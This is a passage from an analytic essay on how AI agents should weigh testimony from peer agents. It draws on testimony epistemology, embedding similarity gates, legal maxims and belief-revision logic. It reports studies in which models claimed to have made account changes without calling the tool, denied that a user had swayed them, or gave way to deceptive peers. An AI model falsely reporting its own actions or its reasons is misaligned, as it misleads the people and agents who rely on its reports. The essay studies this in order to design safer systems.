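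Repeating the question doesn't expose every error. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, asked seven models each question four times and kept the questions that a model got wrong in the same way every time. When a simulated user then asked the model to double-check, without suggesting another answer, it changed its wrong answer in only 3% to 40% of conversations, depending on the model.

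The audit agent, however, is supposed to have opened a file and counted, so it matters more how accurately models report their own actions. Basta and colleagues also had the seven models act as customer-support agents that could change a user's email address by calling a software tool. In 20% of the cases where the user was entitled to the change, Ministral 8B, a small model, said it had made the change without calling the tool. Ministral 14B, a larger model in the same family, did so only once. Fairly small models can evidently report their own actions accurately, but a receiver can't assume that they will.

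Some models also misreport why they changed an answer. After a model gave way to a user, the researchers asked whether the user's message had changed its answer. Most models usually acknowledged that it had, but Ministral 8B denied it in 30.5% of the cases where it had abandoned a correct answer. This figure is rough because the human coders who checked the explanations didn't agree closely on how to classify them.

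### Whether receivers believe what peers tell them

Some models accept their peers' claims far too readily. The fall from 73.0% to 5.4% in *Epistemic Context Learning* comes from an experiment with two peers, one that had answered correctly in all five past rounds and one that had answered wrongly in all five. The model received this history, a new mathematics problem and both peers' new answers. The researchers trained it by rewarding correct final answers, then changed the peers' behaviour in the test. In one version the reliable and unreliable peers swapped roles, and in another both were wrong. The results for Qwen 2.5-3B were as follows.

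| Test condition | Peers give answers only | Peers also show their reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same peer right as before | 73.0% | 86.5% |
| Peers' reliability swapped | 62.2% | 81.1% |
| Both peers wrong | 5.4% | 48.7% |

The same model got 64.9% right when it was trained to work alone, so with two wrong peer answers it did much worse than it could have done without peers. Llama 3.2-3B also did badly when both peers were wrong, and so did both models on programming problems.

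The swap shows that the model hadn't learned which peer to trust. If it had been following the peer with the good record, its accuracy should have collapsed when that peer started giving wrong answers, but it fell by only 10.8 points, or 5.4 points when the peers showed their reasoning. The model was mostly choosing between the two new answers on their apparent merits and ignoring the peers' records.

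The 5.4% figure needs some caution, partly because the model is tiny by current standards. The test also seems to have had just 37 problems, since all the accuracies on it are multiples of 1/37, so 5.4% would be two problems. In every training example, one of the two peers was right, so training rewarded the model for picking one of their answers and never for rejecting both. The result shows how easily training can produce credulity, but not that language models are credulous by nature.

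Larger models conformed much less. In a harder test on general-knowledge questions, each model saw responses from four peers, three of which defended wrong answers containing small, plausible errors. Without any history to go by, GPT-5.2 got 85.6% right when the peers gave only answers and 82.2% when they also gave reasoning, compared with 84.4% alone. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 91.1%, 87.8% and 87.8%. Neither the deceptive peers nor the honest one changed these models' accuracy much.

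Reid's second disposition therefore varies a good deal between models, and it wouldn't justify much even if every model had it, because Reid's argument also needs honest senders. A credulous receiver stores a sender's guesses as facts.

### Judging the record before seeing the answer

The remedy in *Epistemic Context Learning* is close to local reductionism implemented in software. In the first of two stages, the model receives only the past rounds and writes a profile of each peer's reliability. In the second, it receives the profile, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the past rounds. In one version, the model must also name the most reliable peer at the end of the first stage, and it is rewarded during training for naming the right one.

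Hiding the new answers during the first stage was essential. When the researchers offered the reward for naming the reliable peer without splitting the task, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 73.0% to 62.2%. The model had learned to earn the reward by inferring from the new answers which peer was probably reliable. Fricker similarly tells human hearers to rely on how trustworthy they would have judged a speaker to be before hearing a startling report.

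With the task split and the reward in place, the same model got 81.1% right when the peers gave only answers and 100% when they showed their reasoning. The method also helped several larger models that the researchers did not train. When three of the four peers were deceptive and gave only answers, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 84.4% to 97.8% on the general-knowledge questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 90% to 100% on graduate-level science questions.

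The gains were less consistent elsewhere. With deceptive peers, Qwen 3-8B rose from 45% to 50% on the science questions, still below the 52.5% it scored alone. When the peers were ordinary, non-deceptive models, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 90% to 85%. There were only 40 science questions, so a five-point difference is two questions, and the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

Relying on a peer's record also leaves an agent vulnerable if that peer later fails. When the peer with the good record started giving wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. The small models that had ignored the history lost far less accuracy in the same situation, and in some cases gained. The researchers warn about trusted peers that later fail or become compromised.

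The method also depends on the receiver's ability to judge old answers, because the history it uses contains the past questions and the peers' responses but not the correct answers. This suits a strict reductionist, since the receiver's own judgments give it grounds that don't rest on anyone's testimony. But it brings back Coady's problem of scarce evidence. A receiver can't build a record on questions it can't answer or check, so the knowledge-base agent's profile of the auditor would be blank.

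### Whether receivers sense when not to believe

Accepting few claims isn't the same as being good at telling true ones from false ones. Basta and colleagues measured the difference by challenging models on questions that they answered consistently. Where the model's answer was right, a simulated user pushed for a wrong one. Where it was wrong, the user pushed for the right one with the same wording. If H is the share of cases in which the model gives way to a user who is right, and F the share in which it gives way to one who is wrong, its ability to discriminate is

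d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. To take invented numbers, a model that gives way to 80% of correct users and 20% of mistaken ones has a d′ of 1.68. One that gives way to 95% and 80% accepts more corrections, but its d′ is only 0.80.

| Model | Gave way to a user who was wrong | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | at most 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
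| Ministral 3B, 8B and 14B | 53–81% | below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55–97% | below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96–100% | too close to the ceiling to estimate |

The ranges cover different kinds of pressure. Only the two GPT-6 models, the newest of the seven, discriminated well. The Ministral models are small and the other two are older, so current frontier models probably resemble the GPT-6 pair more than the rest. The pressure also came from users, whom developers generally train models to satisfy, so a model may treat a message from another agent differently.

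More forceful wording added little, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give way. Citing a textbook had more effect, even though the citation gave only a title and the models couldn't look it up. It made five of the seven models more likely to give way and four of them worse at telling correction from manipulation. The perspective field in the audit message, "audit agent, sample of 500 records", similarly sounds like evidence, but a receiver without access to the sample can't check it.

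Telling models to be careful mostly made them less likely to change their answers, whether the user was right or wrong. Basta and colleagues instructed three models to change an answer only if an argument or fact survived re-examination. When users claimed authority, the instruction reduced how often Llama gave way to mistaken users from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced how often Llama accepted correct users' answers from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna also gave way less often to both groups and was no better at telling them apart.

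The models did much better when they had something to check. In the customer-support test, company policy allowed them to change an email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never changed the address without that confirmation, in 960 conversations each, whatever the user claimed. Most of Ministral 3B's violations followed a user's claim to authority. Llama was one of the five, even though it had given up nearly every correct answer when challenged. So a model that is poor at judging claims may still be safe if its instructions name a signal that it can verify.

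An agent deciding when not to trust a peer should also consider that peer's record. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested this with a game in which four agents must assemble a four-part password, and each knows one part. An agent can pay a coin to check another part, and an agent that submits a wrong password dies. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three of the agents ran the model being tested, and the fourth followed a script that controlled when it was right. Chen compared how often each model checked its teammates with and without memory of earlier games.

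| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game after a run of reliable play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 |

The four larger models cut their checks by roughly 60–85%. The two smaller ones changed much less, and Chen is inconsistent about whether GPT-5.4-mini's drop is statistically significant. All six models are older than the current leaders, the puzzles were simple arithmetic, and each model played only five runs with a consistently reliable partner.

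Chen reads the drop in checks as trust in the scripted partner, but in each of the four larger models at least seven-tenths of it came from fewer checks on teammates that ran the same model as the checker. Only a minority of the checks were aimed at the scripted partner to begin with. Multiplying the totals by that partner's share gives a fall from about 1.2 to 0.2 checks per game for Opus and from about 0.2 to 0.06 for GPT-5.1. The game shows that these models learn to check less in a team that keeps winning, but it is weaker evidence that they learn whom to trust.

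After the scripted partner made one mistake, GPT-5.1 raised the partner's share of its checks from 7% to 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 3% to 28%. Opus and Sonnet spread their checks over the whole team, including teammates that had made no mistake. Sonnet also responded to the timing of mistakes. It aimed 57% of its checks at the partner after two mistakes in a row, but only 24% when the two mistakes came four games apart. An agent that only counted mistakes would have treated the two cases much more alike. Hume's method of subtracting bad experiences from good ones doesn't describe these models or most people.

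Newer models respond more consistently to evidence about a partner, at least when they are given the rules. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 36 pairs of histories and tested whether their choices changed when they should and otherwise stayed the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed this test on every pair, as did GPT-5.6 Sol, which also made the best choice in both halves of all 36. Sonnet made the best choice in both halves of only 86%, often because it bought more protection than the evidence called for. However, judging whether a check is worth buying is different from judging whether a partner is reliable. The prompts also described how each partner's performance worked, which a real receiver would have to discover.

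Human beings distinguish lies from truths only slightly better than chance, so they don't set a high standard for software agents. Reid required only some sense of when not to trust. The best current models probably have that sense, but the knowledge-base agent would have nothing to apply it to on its first morning.

### A peer whose model can change

Reid could appeal to human nature because people share the same nature and it stays with them. Software peers may run different models that behave very differently, and an operator can replace the model behind a peer between messages. The audit agent that reported accurately in October may run on a different model in November under the same name. A compliance agent that relies on the October recounts would then be judging the audit agent by another system's record. The compliance agent should store the model version with each past report and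 treat an update as a possible undercutting defeater until it has checked some new reports.

The operator can usually learn more than either receiver about how a model behaves. Chen argues that developers can measure a model's habits of trust before deploying it, and an operator could measure a sender's accuracy in the same way. The operator could run the auditor's model on datasets with known numbers of missing consents and record how often the model miscounts, guesses or describes checks it never ran. If the results were good, an anti-reductionist could hold that the knowledge-base agent may believe the auditor's counts by default, much as Goldberg holds that a child may rely on parents who keep bad informants away.

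A strict reductionist would still count the operator's word as testimony, though Fricker would allow an agent to rely on it. On either view, the measurement would cover only what the operator tested. A model that counts consents accurately might still guess when asked why some are missing.

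## Does fit with the receiver's role make a claim more likely to be true?

An operator can measure how often a sender is right, but Xu's gate, the test every incoming message must pass, measures relevance. It could serve as a theory of testimony only if claims that fit the receiver's role were also more likely to be true.

### From acceptance to belief

The case against counting fit as evidence runs:

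1. A field passes the gate because it is close to what the receiver already holds.
2. False fields are as likely to be close as true ones.
3. So passing the gate is no reason to think a field true.
4. The receiver stores what passes and later reasons from it, which amounts to believing it.
5. So the receiver either has some further basis for believing the field or is relying on default trust.

Most of the argument depends on the second step, which Bayes' rule makes more precise:

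odds of truth after passing = odds before × P(passes | true) / P(passes | false).

If 70% of true fields and 70% of false fields pass, the ratio of those rates is 1, so passing doesn't change the odds that a field is true. Role weights alone can't change this, because they depend only on the field's label.

An anti-reductionist may welcome default trust as the result. But the receiver would then have the right to believe a claim because the sender asserted it, so that right would also cover the messages that the gate rejected.

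### A claim and its negation

Suppose the compliance agent has stored "the deletion was approved" and a peer now reports "the deletion was not approved". At most one of these claims is true, but they share a topic and nearly all their words, and software tends to compute very similar vectors for such sentences.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", a paraphrase that human judges rated as almost equivalent. Across nine embedding models, the paraphrase had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.95 with the original, while the negation had 0.93 to 0.97. The negation scored higher in eight models and tied in the ninth. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar case with a long sentence about research grants,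 where the similarity was 0.96 after "very well" was inserted and 0.98 once one of the two sentences was negated.

With one stored memory and a similarity of 0.95, the new report's drift is 0.05 by the formula in Xu's protocol paper and about 0.01 by the one in the fusion paper. Both are below the redundancy limit of 0.10. If the other six fields are also familiar, the compliance agent discards the denial as something it already knows and still believes that somebody approved the deletion.

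Embeddings do carry some information about negation. In Cao's wider test, on the pairs that people had rated most alike, the paraphrase ranked above the negation in 77% of cases. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) compared paraphrases with reversals that kept just as many of the original words. The two best encoders, the programs that turn text into vectors, ranked the paraphrase higher about 79–90% of the time.

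But people don't normally write paraphrases and reversals that way. In Frias's texts, a natural reversal shared about 72% of its words with the original, while a faithful restatement shared about 6%. A gate with a fixed limit therefore mostly measures how much the wording changed. Frias tested a working guard meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same. It raises an alarm when drift exceeds 0.4. It caught none of 56 changes of meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", with a similarity of 0.96. The guard did badly on negations and worse when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed, which is a problem for anyone comparing audit figures.

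These were small sets of short instructions in one project's style, and Frias examined only one deployed system from end to end. Using a different set of 98 sentence pairs, Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, found that contradictions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the original, and duplicates 0.80. Yadav develops memory software that competes with similarity-based systems, but the result agrees with the others.

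Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) also give a reason, in *MOLDCAST*, to expect this from any similarity score. If two sentences are both close to a third, they are close to each other, but two sentences that both contradict a third may agree. For example, "The town had 1,200 residents" and a paraphrase of it both contradict "the town had 1,400 residents", but they don't contradict each other. A score that put contradicting sentences close together would also have to put these two agreeing sentences close together, and so count them as contradicting. A low score couldn't stand for contradiction either, since it usually means that the sentences are about different things.

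### When fit is evidence

The second step of the argument is still too strong as a general claim. If most of a receiver's beliefs are true and well founded, a report that coheres with them is more likely to be true than one that conflicts with them. The compliance agent, for example, should be more doubtful of a report of ninety per cent missing consent, which conflicts with its intake log, than of a report of two per cent.

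Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of a peer's reports are true, and that the receiver's coherence check passes 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Passing the check raises the odds that a report is true from 1.5 to 4.5, which is an 82% chance. Passing is therefore evidence of truth, and a reductionist can accept it as long as the receiver's beliefs don't rest on testimony.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people constantly check what they hear in this way. They call the mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation "epistemic vigilance". Some of these mechanisms assess whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. Others assess the content, which can be more or less believable whoever says it. For example, whether a proof is valid or a claim contradicts itself doesn't depend on the speaker.

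A hearer can't compare a new claim with everything they believe. Sperber and colleagues suggest they don't need to, because understanding a remark and finding its relevance already bring related beliefs to mind. Those beliefs can then provide an "imperfect but cost-effective" check on whether the remark is true. This is the best defence of a gate like Xu's, which already retrieves the memories most closely related to the incoming message, the same ones a coherence check would need.

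The gate averages their vectors and measures a distance, whereas coherence depends on what follows from what. Sperber and colleagues imagine someone who believes that Gil is a doctor and then hears from Lucy that he is only 22. These claims conflict only because the hearer also believes that medical training takes many years. Support can be just as indirect. A note that 510 customers signed up and 500 returned a form is excellent evidence for the auditor's report that about two per cent of consents are missing, yet it shares few words with that report, while "Ninety per cent of records lack consent" contradicts the report and shares nearly all its words.

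Sperber and colleagues also suggest that people assess relevance and trustworthiness through two separate processes, which may run in parallel. They discuss experiments in which Daniel Gilbert's team showed volunteers supposed facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Volunteers who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, which seemed to show that people accept whatever they hear and correct it afterwards. But the volunteers had no use for knowing that a Monishna is not a star. When later experimenters used statements whose falsity would matter, the automatic acceptance disappeared. People apparently take more care over a claim when it is relevant to them. On that model, a high role weight is a reason for an agent to check a claim, but the checking is a separate step.

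### Corrections that never arrive

Checking whether a claim coheres with the receiver's beliefs is only as reliable as those beliefs. If they are wrong, the same check might pass 30% of true reports and 90% of false ones. In the example, passing the check would then lower the odds that a report is true from 1.5 to 0.5, or a 33% chance. Hume's Indian prince rejected true reports of frost because they didn't fit his experience of the weather.

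People can change their minds when a report conflicts with what they believe. Sperber and colleagues distinguish three cases. A hearer who thinks the source unreliable can dismiss the report, as when a drunk in the street says there is a white elephant round the corner. A hearer who trusts the source and holds the old belief loosely can give up the belief, as when you think Gil is in his early twenties but believe him when he tells you he is 29. A hearer who is confident of both the source and the old belief has to lower their confidence in one of them, and usually has to think about which. In all three cases the hearer has noticed the conflict and has some opinion of the source.

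Xu's gate can reject a correction in two ways. If the correction closely follows the wording of the error, as "not approved" follows "approved", it looks like a repeat. Frias tested a redundancy filter from the agent toolkit LangChain and found that it dropped the disagreeing document between 20% and 90% of the time. If the correction comes in unfamiliar terms, it can look irrelevant. Suppose a court has ruled that the wording of the company's consent forms is invalid. A message about the ruling might share so little with the compliance agent's memory that the agent would reject it.

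The agent's early beliefs also affect which beliefs it can acquire later, because it compares each new message with those it has already accepted. If an agent starts out with a mistaken peer, that peer's later mistakes may seem more familiar to it than anyone else's corrections.

### Repeats that carry evidence

Discarding a repeat seems harmless, since the receiver already has the content. Xu appeals to Claude Shannon's theory of information to argue that a paraphrase "carries zero information gain". He is right that reworded copies add no evidence when they come from a single observation, as they did in his deployment.

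A second agent that has made its own observation is another matter. Suppose the compliance agent has no idea whether the deletion was approved, so that the odds are even, and hears that it was from a source that is right 80% of the time. The probability of approval becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.

If another source, equally reliable and independent of the first, says the same, it becomes

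0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94.

The second report contains no new claim about the deletion, but it is new evidence because it lowers the chance that the agent is wrong from one in five to about one in seventeen. The agent's uncertainty about the approval, measured as Shannon entropy, drops from 0.72 bits to 0.32.

The receiver should raise its probability from 0.80 to 0.94 if the second source confirms the approval, and lower it to 0.50 if the source denies the approval. A receiver that discards the second report as redundant stays at 0.80 in both cases.

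Xu's rule offers some protection here, because it treats a message as redundant only if all seven fields are familiar. A second auditor would describe its own viewpoint in the perspective field, and the message would be kept if that description were unfamiliar. But "second audit agent, new sample of 500 records" is not very different from "audit agent, sample of 500 records", even though the new sample makes the second report valuable. An agent that merely copied the first report could pass the test by describing itself in much less familiar words.

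The protocol's pointers to earlier messages are partly meant to help an agent recognise its own claim when a peer sends it back, and Xu wants them to distinguish such echoes from independent confirmation. But a receiver stores nothing for a message it discards as redundant, so it has no record of the second source to follow up. *HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation of agent memory systems, builds the same loss into its definition of a duplicate. Its instructions define two records as duplicates if they convey the same information, so that "keeping only one loses nothing". The judging model receives each record's text and its place in the sequence, but not who sent it.

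### The protocol's substitutes for credibility

Two of the numbers in Xu's system look like measures of how far to trust a claim.

The sender confidence depends only on whether a language model or a keyword program sorted the message into fields. The protocol paper describes confidence as reducing the influence of "low-trust entries", but an auditor that invented its count would get 0.95 if a language model sorted its message, while one that counted every record would get 0.80 if it used the keyword program. The difference hardly affects the outcome. With one fresh stored memory that has a similarity of 0.50 and a confidence of 0.95, and a role weight of 1.0, lowering the sender's confidence from 0.95 to 0.80 raises the drift from about 0.055 to 0.070.

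The other number is the weight that a stored claim gains with use. Xu treats reuse by peers as a sign of high quality and calls the process "a distributed peer review of LLM outputs". Reuse would be evidence of truth if agents reused true claims more often than false ones. They may well do so where a false claim soon causes trouble, as with a wrong command in a program. But every agent that wants to proceed with the release has a use for the claim "The deletion was approved", whether or not it is true.

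Sperber and colleagues argue that an idea's popularity is a good reason to believe it only if people came to it independently, which they usually didn't. They also argue that confidence in an original source should fall as the chain of people passing on its report gets longer, since each of them can misreport it. Xu's weights instead rise once a peer has rewritten the claim. If a second auditor recounted the records from scratch and agreed with the first, the weight wouldn't rise at all, because the second auditor wouldn't have rewritten the first one's message.

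A claim also gains weight when a human acts on it. This is better evidence if the person looked into the matter first, but people can sensibly act on claims they doubt, and under Xu's definition of the rule, doing so could count as validating the claims.

These weights feed back into the gate, because heavier memories contribute more to the vector that the receiver compares with new messages. After many agents have used a false claim, a correction worded differently can match that vector less closely than it would have on the first day.

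### Leaving belief to a later step

Xu could reply that this expects too much of a gate. Agents receive more messages than they can think about, so something has to select the few that deserve attention. In his design, a language model then reasons about the accepted messages, and it could decide what to believe. He calls that reasoning "the next verification target", so he doesn't claim to have tested it. This division of labour is sensible and resembles the two processes that Sperber and colleagues describe. But Xu's software drops rejected messages before they reach the language model, so the model can't consider them.

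The gate would therefore have to record what it discards. A line giving the sender, the claim and the time would be enough for the later step to recover a denial that the gate had misclassified as a repeat, or to count how many sources had reported the same thing.

It would also have to work out how a new claim relates to the stored ones. The judge in *HEAMS* sorts records into duplicates, conflicts, related records and unrelated ones. Its instructions include a useful rule for commitments: a plan never conflicts with a statement of current fact. For example, "The data team will delete the records by Friday" is compatible with "the records are still there on Wednesday". To find possible conflicts in a large store, an agent could use Banerjee and Usbeck's method, which adds a disagreement score to ordinary similarity. On sentences from real Wikipedia revisions, it ranked the contradicting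 sentence above the agreeing one three times as often as the previous method did. But it seems to work largely by detecting the numbers in a sentence, and only 1% of the test cases involved an added or removed negation, so it may be more help with "two per cent" and "ninety per cent" than with "approved" and "not approved".

Finding a conflict between two claims doesn't show which is right. Yadav's software replaces the older statement with the newer one whenever both give a value for the same property of the same thing. This works well for facts that change, such as when a service moves from port 8000 to port 8080. In tests on such facts, the rule cut outdated answers from 15–40% to 3% or less. But when two auditors disagree about the same version of a dataset, reporting second doesn't make an auditor more likely to be right, and the rule could replace a careful count with a careless one.

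So the later step needs some basis for preferring one source to another, or for believing a single uncontradicted source. A reductionist would ask for the sender's record on this kind of question. An anti-reductionist would let the agent believe the sender without that record, but only if the agent has no undefeated defeater. A peer's report that the deletion was not approved could be one. An agent whose gate discards such reports has not shown the alertness that Goldberg and Henderson require. Until the agent can examine those reports, it should record the approval only as a peer's report.

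## Can one part of a message be trusted when another part is not?

An agent that finds one field of a message to be false has to decide whether to trust the others. Courts face the same problem with witnesses, and lawyers once answered it with the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, or "false in one thing, false in everything". In *Kinard v. United States* (1980), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals traced the maxim to a common-law rule that disqualified convicted felons as witnesses. Perjury was a felony, so if jurors found that a witness had lied at the trial, they had to disregard all of that witness's testimony. The rule came to America as a mandatory jury instruction, but few courts followed it, and by 1980 only Georgia still did.

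The maxim rests on an argument about character. *Gillett v. Wimer* (1856) quotes Justice Joseph Story, who asked what ground for belief remains once someone has shown "gross insensibility to the difference between right and wrong". If a lie reveals the witness's character, it bears on everything else the witness says. Even so, the judges in that case thought it better for courts never to order a jury to reject all of a witness's testimony.

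In *Kinard*, two store detectives testified against a man accused of trying to steal four sheets and two pillowcases. One said they hadn't discussed the case before the trial, and the other said they had. The defence wanted the judge to tell jurors that they could disregard the testimony of a witness who had wilfully lied about something material. The appeal court upheld the judge's refusal and abandoned the instruction for future cases. It reasoned that jurors already know they may disbelieve a liar, and that giving the instruction hints that the judge thinks somebody has lied. It also quoted John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a leading treatise on evidence and called all but the weakest form of the maxim behind the instruction "absolutely false as a maxim of life".

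Some states keep a permissive version of the "false in one" rule. If a witness deliberately lied about a significant fact, New Jersey Courts' *False in One* (1998) lets jurors reject all of the witness's testimony or believe some of it. An Oregon statute, quoted in the Oregon Court of Appeals' *State v. Chemxananou* (2022), provides that a witness who is false in one part "may be distrusted in others".

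The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, publishes a model jury instruction called *Credibility of Witnesses*, last updated in August 2026. It allows jurors to believe all, part or none of what a witness says. It reminds them that people often forget things or make mistakes, and that two people may remember the same event differently. If jurors decide that a witness deliberately said something untrue about an important matter, they may disbelieve the rest too, or accept the part they think is true.

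This leaves jurors to decide when one falsehood should count against everything else. A programmer needs a more definite rule, and simple probability helps supply one.

### When errors share a cause

Suppose the compliance agent counts the records again and finds that the audit agent's figure is wrong. Whether it should doubt the other fields too depends on whether the cause of the error also affects them.

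To take invented numbers, say that a peer is careful with probability 0.8 and otherwise careless. Each field from a careful peer is right 95% of the time, and each field from a careless peer 60% of the time. Before any check, the chance that a given field is right is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88.

A careful peer gets a field wrong 5% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time. After finding one wrong field, the receiver should therefore put the chance that the peer is careful at

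(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40) = 0.04 / 0.12 = 1/3.

The chance that any other field is right falls to 1/3 × 0.95 + 2/3 × 0.60, or about 0.72. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

| What the receiver has found | Chance that the peer is careful | Chance that another field is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing yet | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| one field right | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| one field wrong | 0.33 | 0.72 |
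| two fields wrong | 0.06 | 0.62 |

One error lowers the estimate by 16 percentage points, while one success raises it by only two. After one wrong field, the receiver would need to find five right ones to bring the estimate back to 0.88, and the audit message has only four other fields.

Still, even two wrong fields leave the rest more likely right than wrong, so these numbers don't justify rejecting the whole message as false. The maxim is justified only if the source might be much worse. If the alternative to a careful peer is a deceiver whose fields are right only 10% of the time, one wrong field lowers the chance that each of the others is right from 0.78 to about 0.25. Story seems to have had such a deceiver in mind, although most liars tell a lie among many true statements.

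Now suppose that the peer's errors are independent across topics, so that its care with consent forms is unrelated to its care with dates. The probability that the release date is correct then stays at 0.88 whether the count is right or wrong. The receiver can discard one field and trust the others as much as before.

Most real peers will fall somewhere between these cases. Opening the wrong version of the dataset would make the count unreliable but not a release date copied from the calendar, while a habit of making things up could make any field unreliable. So a receiver that finds an error should try to learn the cause before adjusting its trust in the rest. The instruction that the District of Columbia court abandoned contained a similar test, because it applied only to a fact "about which the witness could not reasonably be mistaken". A false statement about such a fact is probably a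 lie, and a willingness to lie is more likely than a lapse of memory to affect other answers.

There is a little evidence on how often falsehoods occur together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) used a collection of news articles in which annotators had labelled every mention of an event. About 2.1% of the mentions were labelled certainly false, and pairs of false mentions within one article were about twice as common as expected by chance, so finding one false mention raises the chance that another in the same article is false from about 2% to 4%. The effect is small, and it may have little to do with errors. Such labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that two companies did not merge would contain a "false" mention.

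### Selective revision

Logicians have described partial acceptance more formally, usually starting from AGM, a theory named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. In this theory an agent has a set of beliefs K, which includes everything that follows from them. When it learns α, it forms a new set, K * α, which contains α and keeps as many of the old beliefs as it consistently can. The agent always accepts what it is told, so AGM is a poor model of someone listening to a witness.

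Fermé and Hansson (1999), in *Selective revision*, put a filter in front of this operation. The filter f picks out the credible part of the new information, and the agent revises by that part alone:

K ∘ α = K * f(α).

Garapa (2022) repeats their example, in which a parent comes home and his youngest daughter tells him that a dinosaur broke her grandmother's vase in the living room. He will probably believe that the vase is broken, but not that a dinosaur broke it. Here α is the daughter's whole story and f(α) is the claim that the vase is broken. Garapa adds that the parent should fully accept that his daughter told him this story. An agent relies on the same distinction when it records that the audit agent reported a figure, rather than recording the figure itself as fact.

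The choice of f, not the equation itself, determines which part of α counts as credible. Fermé and Hansson typically require that α imply f(α), so the receiver can't add anything to what the speaker said. They also assume that the agent accepts all of α whenever α doesn't contradict K.

This second assumption is even more permissive than the anti-reductionists' presumptive right. An agent that believed the auditor was a habitual liar would still have to accept every report that didn't contradict its beliefs, because distrusting a speaker doesn't contradict what the speaker says. Only rebutting defeaters, not undercutting ones, could block acceptance. Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, object that an agent has no reason to accept something from an untrusted source just because it is consistent with the agent's current beliefs. The objection seems right,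 especially for a newcomer such as the knowledge-base agent, whose beliefs about customer data are consistent with almost any report.

### Trust-sensitive revision

Booth and Hunter base the filter on what the receiver thinks the source can tell apart. In their example, a doctor examines the throat of a patient wearing a necklace, then tells the patient that they have a viral infection and that the jewel in the necklace is not a diamond. The patient has good reason to believe the diagnosis but hardly any to believe the remark about the jewel.

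The operation works as follows.

1. The receiver lists the possible states of the world. There are four here, because the patient may be sick or healthy and the diamond real or fake.
2. It groups together the states that it doesn't trust the source to tell apart. The doctor can tell sickness from health but not a real diamond from a fake, so one group contains both states in which the patient is sick, and the other contains both states in which the patient is healthy.
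3. It finds every group that contains a state in which the report is true, and takes the report to mean only that the truth lies somewhere in those groups.
4. Among the states that remain, it believes in whichever its earlier beliefs make most plausible.

The doctor's report is true in only one state, where the patient is sick and the diamond is fake. That state belongs to the "sick" group, so the patient learns only that they are sick. They believed the diamond was real before the report and still do, because being sick with a real diamond still seems more plausible to them than being sick with a fake one.

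This last belief depends on how the patient ranks the states. *Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014), an earlier version of the theory, treats all the states the patient had ruled out as equally plausible. Hunter reports the same outcome, but with that ranking the patient should end up with no opinion about the diamond. A receiver can therefore lose a belief about one topic by accepting a report about another, even if it ignores what the source said about the first.

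For the doctor, a list of trusted topics would work as well as groups of states. Hunter prefers states because expertise doesn't always match the available labels. A doctor may know a lot about lung infections in factory workers but little about them in astronauts. The field labels in Xu's messages are just as coarse. The audit agent may be excellent at finding missing consents but poor at finding security holes, yet it would report both under "issue".

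Under the model, a receiver may also accept a large claim from a source but reject part of that claim when the source reports it alone. Booth and Hunter imagine a lamp that takes two batteries. It shines brightly when both work, dimly when one works and not at all when neither does. Suppose that Ann supplies one battery, which she believes is good, and her adversary Bob supplies the other and tests the lamp in private. If Bob tells her that his battery works, she should not accept it, because he may have seen a dim light and assumed that her battery was the dead one. If he tells her that both work, she can believe him under the model, because she trusts him to recognise a bright light.

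This makes the rule open to manipulation. If Bob wants Ann to believe that his battery works, he can tell her that both do, even after seeing a dim light. Booth and Hunter accept this as a consequence of trusting someone to draw a distinction. The problem is more serious for agents that may deceive one another, because the theory covers expertise but not honesty.

Trust-sensitive revision also does not cover how trust changes. If the doctor turns out to be wrong about the infection, the operation does not change the patient's groups, on that topic or any other. An agent using it would still need something like the careful-or-careless calculation to lower its trust in a peer after an error.

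### Fields that need each other

A receiver may trust a peer on the topic of one field and still be misled by reading that field alone. The audit message has "two per cent of records lack consent" in the issue field and "sample of 500 records" in the perspective field. A reader who sees only the issue field will probably think somebody checked the whole dataset.

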